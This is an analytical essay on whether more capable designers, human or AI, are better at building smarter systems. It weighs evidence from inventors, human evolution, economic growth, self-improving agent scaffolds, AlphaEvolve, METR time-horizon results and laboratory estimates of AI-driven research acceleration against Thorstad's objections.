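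These hundreds of thousands of data points of the second kind support the view that more intelligent people make better designers. But most patents have nothing to do with AI, and an engineer who improves a paper mill counts as much as one who improves a learning algorithm. The results also concern whether a man invented anything, not how good the invention was.

Data on IQ and patents also can't show whether design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence. IQ scores are set by convention to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores 135 has done better than about 99% of people, but isn't 35% more intelligent in any meaningful sense than someone who scores 100. Similarly, someone who is five times as likely to hold a patent doesn't necessarily have five times the design capacity. A larger sample wouldn't solve this problem of scale.

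Other researchers have followed people with exceptional ability. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, is due to last 50 years, and covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. For four of the groups, the researchers selected children of about 12 using the SAT, a test for much older students, so that even very able children would not all get top marks.

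*Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of long-term studies of this kind, reports that gifted students go on to earn doctorates, publish and obtain patents at two to eight times the rate of the general population. It also reports no apparent threshold, even among gifted people, beyond which more ability stops mattering. This is evidence against the idea that the benefits of intelligence run out near the top of the human range. But that range is narrow compared with the hundredfold rise in Chalmers's argument, and studies of people can't show what happens above that range.

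### The hominid record

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky looks for evidence over a wider range, in the evolution of human intelligence. This argument doesn't need any case of a smarter designer. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, so we should be able to judge how hard each improvement was by how long it took. If returns had diminished sharply, each step would have taken many times longer than the last. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.

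A critic can object that these markers are arbitrary and that the later step might have been much smaller. Yudkowsky answers that the evidence from brain sizes, throat shapes, tools and campfires looks like steady or slightly accelerating progress. He adds that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the rest by having far better poison. This second point is weaker, because several hominid species once lived at the same time and a small advantage may have been enough for one to outlast the others.

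The next step is to replace natural selection with a designer that gets better as it goes. Yudkowsky concludes that if a constant process got steady returns, researchers who keep making themselves smarter should improve explosively. We can check this with the growth exponent p. Let E be the total effort spent on improving minds so far and A the ability that results, and suppose that A = E^a. With natural selection, effort accumulates at a constant rate. If a mind instead supplies the effort itself, at a rate equal to its own ability, then dE/dt = A, and it follows that:

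dA/dt = aA^(2−1/a)

So p is 2 − 1/a. If ability rose in proportion to effort, a is 1 and p is 1, which gives exponential growth. If ability rose with the square of effort, p is 1.5, which gives a singularity. If it rose with the square root of effort, p is 0, and ability goes up by the same amount every year.

The fossils therefore support faster-than-exponential growth only if a was above 1. Brain size did grow somewhat faster over time, but Yudkowsky accepts that this could be because selection for intelligence became stronger, in which case returns to effort may have been constant. That puts p at about 1, which is the threshold. Exponential growth could still be very fast if AI systems work much faster than evolution, but the argument then depends largely on that difference in speed.

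Yudkowsky has a good mathematical argument against the idea that much stronger selection hid diminishing returns. A mutation that gives its bearers a fitness advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the population, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the probability is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With a hundredth of that advantage, the probability would be 0.06% and the time almost 77,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is longer than the time since *Homo erectus*. So the improvements can't have become vastly less valuable, or they would mostly have stopped spreading.

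But natural selection rewards having more children, and greater intelligence may help with that more or less than it helps with designing minds. Yudkowsky gives the example of sexual selection. If everyone prefers the partner who seems even slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in ability can lead to many more children. Successive changes to the brain could therefore have added less and less ability while still leading to about as many extra children.

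Brain size is separate evidence. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If more efficient brain structures had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, brains should have shrunk. They grew, so better structures must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky uses this to argue against the claim that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, since evolution needed only a fourfold increase. But Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and he accepts that the returns to larger brains may have levelled off in recent evolution.

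#### Culture and population

The most impressive evidence for the power of human brains is that people have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't. But there are also far more people than chimpanzees, and people can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned. The more of the gap we attribute to population and culture, the less we can attribute to better brains. Yudkowsky sets out this counter-argument at length. In its strongest version, human ancestors crossed a threshold once, when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and no AI can gain as much by crossing it again.

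Yudkowsky replies that brains and culture depend on each other. Chimpanzees that could pass on their skills perfectly would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. People may also be barely over the threshold for accumulating knowledge, since we can't copy skills directly between brains, whereas AI systems might be able to. A critic can answer that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky points to the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, although it came long after people could accumulate knowledge. He grants that raw growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was a one-off.

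Salamon and Bostrom combine the two explanations in *The Intelligence Explosion*. Relatively minor changes in the brain led to language and culture, which allowed larger populations, which in turn produced more ideas. If this is right, the human advantage over chimpanzees doesn't measure the return on better brains alone. The hominid record has the same problem, because tools and campfires are partly products of culture.

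#### Planets without observers

There may also be a selection effect, because nobody exists to observe the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky illustrates this with many lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. The few people who succeed will have spent about as long, on average, on a hundred-hour lock as on a ten-hour one, so you can't tell from their times which locks were harder.

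Evolution on Earth might similarly have got through an extremely unlikely step in what looks like a normal time. But among lockpickers who succeed, the times at which they open the hard locks should be spread across the five hours. The few million years from Australopithecus to modern humans are such a small part of the history of life that they probably didn't include a step this unlikely. So the selection effect could hide how hard earlier steps were, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, without undermining the part of the record that the argument uses.

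### Blind evolution and deliberate engineers

*We already have good broad theories of intelligence*, a blog post replying to Staniford, compares natural selection with human engineers. Mindless natural selection took billions of years to produce human-level intelligence, and people might do it in a few thousand. The post calls this the best evidence that greater intelligence makes an agent better at creating intelligence, and notes that Staniford accepted half of this evidence by expecting machines to approach the human level this century.

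The comparison is useful because two very different designers face the same task, but it has some obvious flaws. People started with working brains to study, whereas evolution started with chemicals. Evolution also wasn't trying to produce intelligence, and in 2011 the human half of the comparison was still a forecast.

A deeper problem is that natural selection doesn't belong on a scale of intelligence, even at the low end. If its intelligence is zero, it produced something infinitely more intelligent than itself when it produced people, while people had not produced anything more intelligent than themselves when the blogger wrote. Taken literally, that would support the opposite of Staniford's law, since the least intelligent designer surpassed itself by the most. Comparing natural selection with human designers shows that foresight speeds up design, but it doesn't show how design capacity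 changes between one thinking designer and a smarter one.

Yudkowsky explains that foresight gives engineers an advantage over natural selection. Natural selection can't work toward a distant goal, because every intermediate form has to be useful. That is why it has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel first. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day, far less time than natural selection needs to spread one useful mutation. Yudkowsky infers that each improvement in intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution.

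Suppose engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach the level of modern humans, since evolution covered that last stretch quickly. He accepts that difficulty for engineers could follow a different pattern from difficulty for evolution, but he sees no reason to expect it. Even if he is right, the inference applies only up to the human level, because evolution provides no evidence of how hard the steps above it are.

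### Long-run growth

Some writers look at the whole history of the human economy instead. Salamon and Bostrom estimate that a few hundred thousand years ago, humanity's productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC that much growth took two centuries, and today it takes about ninety minutes.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed a mechanism. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea at once, and better technology lets the land support more people. If N is the size of the population and c a constant, the simplest version is:

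dN/dt = cN²

This is the earlier growth equation with an exponent of 2, so every time the population doubles, the next doubling takes half as long. Kremer found that the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population for most of history. He also compared regions that lost contact with one another when sea levels rose at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These regions provide several partly independent tests of the mechanism instead of a single curve.

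In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, David Roodman (2020) fitted a related model, which allows for random shocks, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. The median date for output to become infinite was 2047. He didn't expect that to happen literally, but took the result as a sign that steady growth may not be the normal state of the world economy.

Thorstad warns about such extrapolations. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if population growth continued on its course, the number of people would become infinite in 2026. World population grew very fast, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Then growth slowed, and the projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100.

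A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, still regards accelerating growth as one of the more robust long-term patterns in world history. If so, a forecast that it will continue doesn't need extraordinary evidence. The commenter accepts that this doesn't imply an intelligence explosion. In the same discussion, Thorstad tells another reader that acceleration has to last a long time to have the effect the hypothesis claims, because otherwise the result is like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history.

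The more basic objection to the premise about intelligence is that these figures measure people and output. Population and output accelerated while human brains stayed roughly the same, so the long-run record contains almost no variation in designers' intelligence and can't show that smarter designers find the next step easier. The record does support the claim that more researchers can speed up progress.

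### When one case is enough

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion, while at other times countless instances prove little. A chemist who carefully measures a property of a newly discovered substance in one sample will expect it in every other sample. But people who had seen thousands of black crows could not be sure that all crows were black. The cases differ because we already have good reason to think that samples of a pure substance behave alike, but no similar reason to think that a species can have only one colour.

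Someone who understands a mechanism well enough may not need even one past case to predict what it will do. Before the 1942 nuclear reaction in Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi calculated how many layers of uranium the pile would need. As Yudkowsky describes, Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before the last stage, Fermi announced that this time the level would keep climbing, and it did. Someone extrapolating from the earlier stages would have predicted that it would level off again.

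The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about inflation and unemployment in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between the two while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, but when the bank changed its policy, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doublings came from human engineers working at human speed, so we shouldn't expect the same timetable if the engineers think a million times as fast.

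Hanson prefers the outside view, predicting a new case from the record of similar ones. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. He compares the arrival of machine intelligence with earlier accelerations, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, and warns that it is far too easy to invent new theories about things nobody has seen.

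It is hard to decide which cases are similar. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and one participant in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky argues that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones. He also admits, as Hanson worried, that complicated theories are hard to test against limited data.

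We understand some parts of the mechanism behind the premise very well. A program that runs on a chip twice as fast will finish the same calculation in half the time, and nobody needs a large sample to believe this. But nobody has an equally good theory of how much design capacity a designer gains from greater intelligence, or of how hard each further improvement is to find. Yudkowsky says that we lack a strong grasp of the space of possible cognitive algorithms, so we can't have Fermi's kind of confidence. He also doubts that a single law exists, since different investments in intelligence have brought very different returns.

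### The opposite law

The same lack of cases is a problem for the opposite law, that smarter agents find it harder to produce something smarter still. Supporting it would take cases in which more intelligent designers had more trouble surpassing themselves than less intelligent ones did, and the studies of inventors and the hominid record contain none. People's failure to build anything smarter than themselves by 2011 doesn't support this law either, because chimpanzees had also failed, and we can't tell from two failures which species found the task harder.

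Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is such an extraordinary claim that we should give it a low probability until its defenders produce strong evidence. That can be a good reason to doubt an explosion, but it doesn't support the opposite law. An explosion could fail in several other ways, and a sceptic doesn't have to say which one will happen. Someone who asserts the opposite law makes a much more specific claim and needs evidence for it, just as Good did.

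Yudkowsky replies that sceptics also have a claim to defend, because we know of no reason why improving a mind should become sharply harder just above the human level, which has no special place among possible levels of intelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a barrier there. It is weaker against a gradual decline in returns, which could have begun long before the human level and doesn't depend on anything special happening there.

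## Are more capable AI systems better at improving AI?

The evidence from inventors and fossils is indirect. But AI systems now do part of the work of building other AI systems, and some are clearly more capable than others, so researchers can test the first step of the explosion argument directly by checking whether more capable systems are better at AI research.

A clean test would give several models of different capability the same improvement task, compute and time, and measure the system each produced. It would also allow many attempts, because design capacity is the best an agent can do, which may be far above its average. Suppose model A scores 100 on some scale and model B scores 120. A builds a successor that scores 110, and B builds one that scores 126. This result would support the weak premise, since the more capable model built the better system. It would count against the proportionality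 thesis, because B is 20% more capable than A but its successor is only about 15% better than A's.

The successors would then have to take the same test, this time as designers, since the argument is about a series. This would be very expensive, because every entry needs its own training run. The published experiments simplify the test, most often by leaving the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and most of its ability depends on them. The model usually runs inside an ordinary program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and files and sets how many attempts it gets.

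### Programs that rewrite their own scaffolds

Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They wrote a short program, the seed improver, that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Then they applied the improver to its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

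Each improver produces the next one, Iₜ, when given a scoring function û, its own code and the language model L. The score measures how much an improver raises the performance of other programs on ordinary tasks, such as recovering a hidden rule from data with some wrong answers. It doesn't directly measure skill at self-improvement, but Zelikman and colleagues expected that an improver good at improving other programs would also be good at improving itself.

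With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average from round to round. The model itself introduced established search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, into the improver's code. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse on average. Only the language model differed, so in this respect the comparison is close to the clean test. It suggests that a designer can be too weak to start the process, because its changes leave the next round with a worse improver.

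Zelikman and colleagues didn't call the process full recursive self-improvement because GPT-4 itself stayed the same throughout. They also set the goal themselves. When they gave the model a plain-English description of the scoring function instead of its source code, substantial improvements became rarer. The runs lasted only a few rounds, so we can't tell where the gains would have levelled off. A comparison of three models also can't show whether improvements grow in proportion to the ability of the model making them.

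In *Darwin Godel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a longer experiment named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the researchers used tests instead. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks some of these agents, which edit their own code to produce new agents. It then tests the new agents on programming tasks, adds the working ones to the archive and discards the rest.

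After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose among them.

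Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without self-modification. The original agent made all the changes, so later agents never used their better coding skills to build the next one. The best score on SWE-bench reached 39%, which means that 19 of the 30 points the full system gained didn't require better designers. The other 11 did. In another version, the agents modified themselves but had no archive to branch out from, and the score reached only 23%. So better designers helped, but only in combination with a broad search, and the search alone achieved more than self-modification alone. The runs were too expensive to repeat many times, so the exact split may be partly due to luck.

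Only the scaffold changed in this experiment too, and people chose the benchmark. Better scaffolds can bring out more of a model's ability, but only up to the model's limit. Later models did much better. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set from which Zhang and colleagues had drawn their sample. This fits Ord's expectation that quick improvements to the software around a model will run out if the model stays the same.

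The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two newer systems that extend the idea. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. Wang and colleagues designed the other, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, to choose better parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine tends to pick agents with high test scores, but Wang and colleagues found that a high score doesn't reliably predict how good an agent's descendants will be, so their system judges an agent by the scores of all its descendants.

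Their finding is a problem for the premise because it is experimental evidence that greater ability doesn't always bring greater design capacity, as critics have said of human inventors. Among agents that share the same weights, the best programmer may not be the best at producing better programmers. But such agents differ much less in ability than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, and a relationship that is strong over a wide range of ability can disappear among agents of similar ability.

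The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also couldn't change the outer procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this has produced gains in several domains. Making this procedure editable brings the experiments closer to Good's argument, in which the skill of making improvements also improves, but the underlying language model still doesn't change.

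### Improving parts of real AI systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, helped train the models it runs on. It has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and develops the best ones further. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

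Gemini helped make its own training cheaper, which completes a feedback loop, but a very weak one. It would take 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle takes months. AlphaEvolve also improved only one component of the training code. The faster code trains the same model at lower cost, so it could make the next Gemini more intelligent only if the company spent the savings on more training.

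People decide what AlphaEvolve works on. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts use it, reports that they have to supply a problem description and a first program, usually a naive one. Some spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In the terms of the explosion argument, people still did a large part of the design work.

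Google DeepMind tested whether a better model makes AlphaEvolve better. AlphaEvolve normally combines a small, fast model with a larger one. With only a small model, it got worse results on the test problems. This agrees with the Self-Taught Optimizer experiment, but unlike in that experiment, the weaker model still made progress.

Anthropic has come closer to the clean test by giving successive Claude models the same task. Each model gets a program that trains a small language model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, made it about three times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

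More capable models were therefore much better at an actual piece of AI engineering, and over these 11 months the gains hadn't levelled off. But a model that scores 52 on Anthropic's test is unlikely to speed up Anthropic's own training by anything like that factor. The test's program starts out slow, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers had already worked hard on the Gemini code that AlphaEvolve made 23% faster. The test also has an upper limit, since no rewriting can make a program faster than its hardware allows. And it measures skill at research but not the intelligence of the resulting system, because the small language model that comes out at the end is no cleverer than before.

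### METR's comparisons with skilled people

METR tests models from many companies on a wider range of tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, however quickly the model works. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and records how long the successful ones take. It then fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from this human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

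A model with a two-hour horizon can always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's results with new, harder tasks. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR also set optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make something perform as well as possible. These are closer to design than tasks with a single right answer. On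 METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

These tests show that newer, generally more capable models are also better at many of the tasks that make up AI research. Whether the improvement is proportionate depends on the scale used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of two to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises fairly regularly with each doubling of human time, so the more recent doublings are easier to compare with one another.

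The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR's original analysis had treated as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend.

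The tasks also leave out some kinds of work, which may matter more. METR designs most of them so that a program can mark the answers, and its professionals come to each one with little background knowledge, like newly hired staff. In earlier work, METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The November report therefore included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

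Designing a good test is an ordinary part of AI research, so the models' failure at it, alongside their success at optimisation, shows that "skill at AI research" is a collection of abilities that have grown at different rates. A plausible reason for the gap is that, as Ord points out, AI systems may improve less on tasks where software can't check the answer. It is hard to reward a model in training for choosing a promising research direction, because the result may not be clear for months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the same pattern in benchmarks, where the measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Still, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap isn't evidence of a permanent barrier.

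### Research speed inside the laboratories

AI companies can observe their models on real research instead of test problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company expected overall progress to speed up by less than these gains suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up or release a system.

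OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, tracks how much staff use agents, what this costs compared with their salaries, how researchers divide their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. It also tracks the models' scores on a combined index of capability. Only this index measures the AI systems that the research produces. The other figures measure activity, which can increase without better results. For example, if programming takes half of a researcher's time, even instant programming would at most double their output, however much more code they produced.

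The results vary greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models. An AI system would have to improve that software, among other things, to make AI research cheaper.

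Naam, the software engineer who had described Intel as a self-improving superintelligence, uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's results to the best models of September gives 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

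Part of this gap comes from which models are compared. When Naam matches the estimates to the models that OpenAI and Google staff were actually using, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the tasks that staff give to agents may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam considers. The 80% success threshold matters too, because agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided are obviously useful, even if they reach 80% only on very short ones. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding about messy tasks. Benchmarks seem to rank models fairly well by research ability while poorly predicting how much of a researcher's job the models can do.

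#### Anthropic's estimates

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had to leave out most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic considered it useful to competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the remaining figures.

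METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

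Burtsev noted that more compute or more staff can also speed up progress. METR guessed that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. Anthropic removed much of the reasoning behind this estimate, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

The estimates have gone up over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in that for a later Haiku model and then to METR's 1.9. Each is a new estimate of the trend from more data, so the increases don't measure the effects of three increasingly capable assistants. Mowshowitz also discusses the possibility that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and has continued at the old rate since. The public models are consistent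 with this, but Mowshowitz argues that the internal models are not. The difference matters for the premise because we would expect a lasting rise in the rate if better models keep making better researchers, whereas a single jump would show that one model was unusually good.

Even people with access to the data disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated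 research.

#### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI doubles the speed of progress, it must speed up researchers by more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on things that AI hasn't accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Suppose half of the growth in capability used to come from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If total growth doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms originally supplied two-thirds of the growth, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

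Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers' work. Suppose the two are equally important and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before. In Cotra's simple model, finding better algorithms two to three times as fast then requires researchers' work to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten to account for the easiest ideas running out. Every researcher at Anthropic would then be doing ten days' work each day.

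Anthropic staff report a factor of about 12. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because that estimate depends on the assumed importance of compute and could easily be half or twice as large. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, although they had taken 19% longer. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Today's tools are far better than those of 2025, but people may still find it hard to judge how long the work would have taken without them.

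### How much of the premise does this support?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Only the first stage concerns the link between capability and skill at research. Davidson thinks METR's results show that this stage is much stronger than expected. A moderate rise on the capability index brought a large rise in quality-adjusted research labour.

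It is hard to infer the proportionality thesis from this. Using "moderate" and "large" here means comparing points on an index with multiples of labour, and there is no natural way to convert between them. The amount of labour also depends on how many agents a company runs, and according to OpenAI's figures, its researchers' use of agents is growing rapidly. If a company switches to a better agent and also runs ten times as many, some of the extra labour comes from the larger number of agents. To separate the effect of better agents from that of more agents, a laboratory would have to give successive models the same compute and research problem, and publish how good the resulting systems were.

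The weak premise has much better support. GPT-4 improved a code-improving program that GPT-3.5 made worse, AlphaEvolve did better with a larger model, later Claude models achieved much larger speed-ups than earlier ones on the same task, and METR's time horizons have risen for years. These results range from models in 2023 that couldn't reliably improve a short program to models in 2026 that complete some tasks of a day or more. The main exception, from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, concerns agents that share the same weights.

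An intelligence explosion needs the bounded premise, that gains stay large enough over many generations. The evidence covers only part of this process. In the experiments where AI systems repeatedly modified themselves, the weights stayed fixed. The weights did change from one Claude model to the next, but people ran the research and chose its goals. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's history of how it uses AI, describes today's agents as able to run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It places "closing the loop", when models could build and train their successors themselves, at an unspecified date in the future. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, which would at least show how near that point is.

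The models' uneven abilities also limit how far we can extend the trend. In Chalmers's terms, the best candidate so far for a self-amplifying capacity is skill at research tasks with checkable results. That could be enough if such tasks make up most of AI research, or if progress on them soon brings better judgement too. If judgement keeps lagging, people will still have to choose the problems and design the tests, and their speed will limit how fast each new generation of AI arrives.

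## Does each gain in intelligence get harder to find?

More capable AI systems do better at many research tasks, but the research may get harder as AI improves. Staniford suggested that the law of intelligence might be the reverse, with smarter agents having more trouble producing something smarter than themselves.

People who say that gains in intelligence get harder to find may mean different things, with very different consequences. They may mean that each improvement takes more work than the last, which would slow progress by an amount that depends on how fast research effort grows in the meantime. Or they may mean that intelligence has a ceiling, which would make superintelligence impossible only if the ceiling were close to the human level.

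Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes the most detailed case for doubting that AI could improve itself fast enough, for long enough, to cause an intelligence explosion. Thorstad gives five reasons: good ideas get harder to find, a bottleneck in one part of a process slows the rest, physical limits rule out some ways to improve, performance grows more slowly than the resources put into it, and such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Thorstad doesn't argue that an explosion is physically impossible.

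### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

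Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad rightly corrects Bostrom's argument that roughly constant design effort doubled computing capacity every 18 months.

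But this eighteenfold fall was spread over 21 or 22 doublings, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for 43 years. Each doubling therefore took only about 14% more research than the one before, far below the 100% at which a speed explosion stops accelerating.

Suppose that AI researchers running on the latest chips had done all the work of improving them, that chip speed had doubled with the number of transistors, and that factories had kept up. The first doubling would have taken 24 months, the second 14 and the third 8, and the whole series would have taken 4.7 years, compared with four years in the original speed explosion. Thorstad is right to warn that even a slow fall in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but research capacity grows over the same cycles. After 20 doublings, the next one would take about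 15 times as much work as the first, while the researchers would be working a million times as fast.

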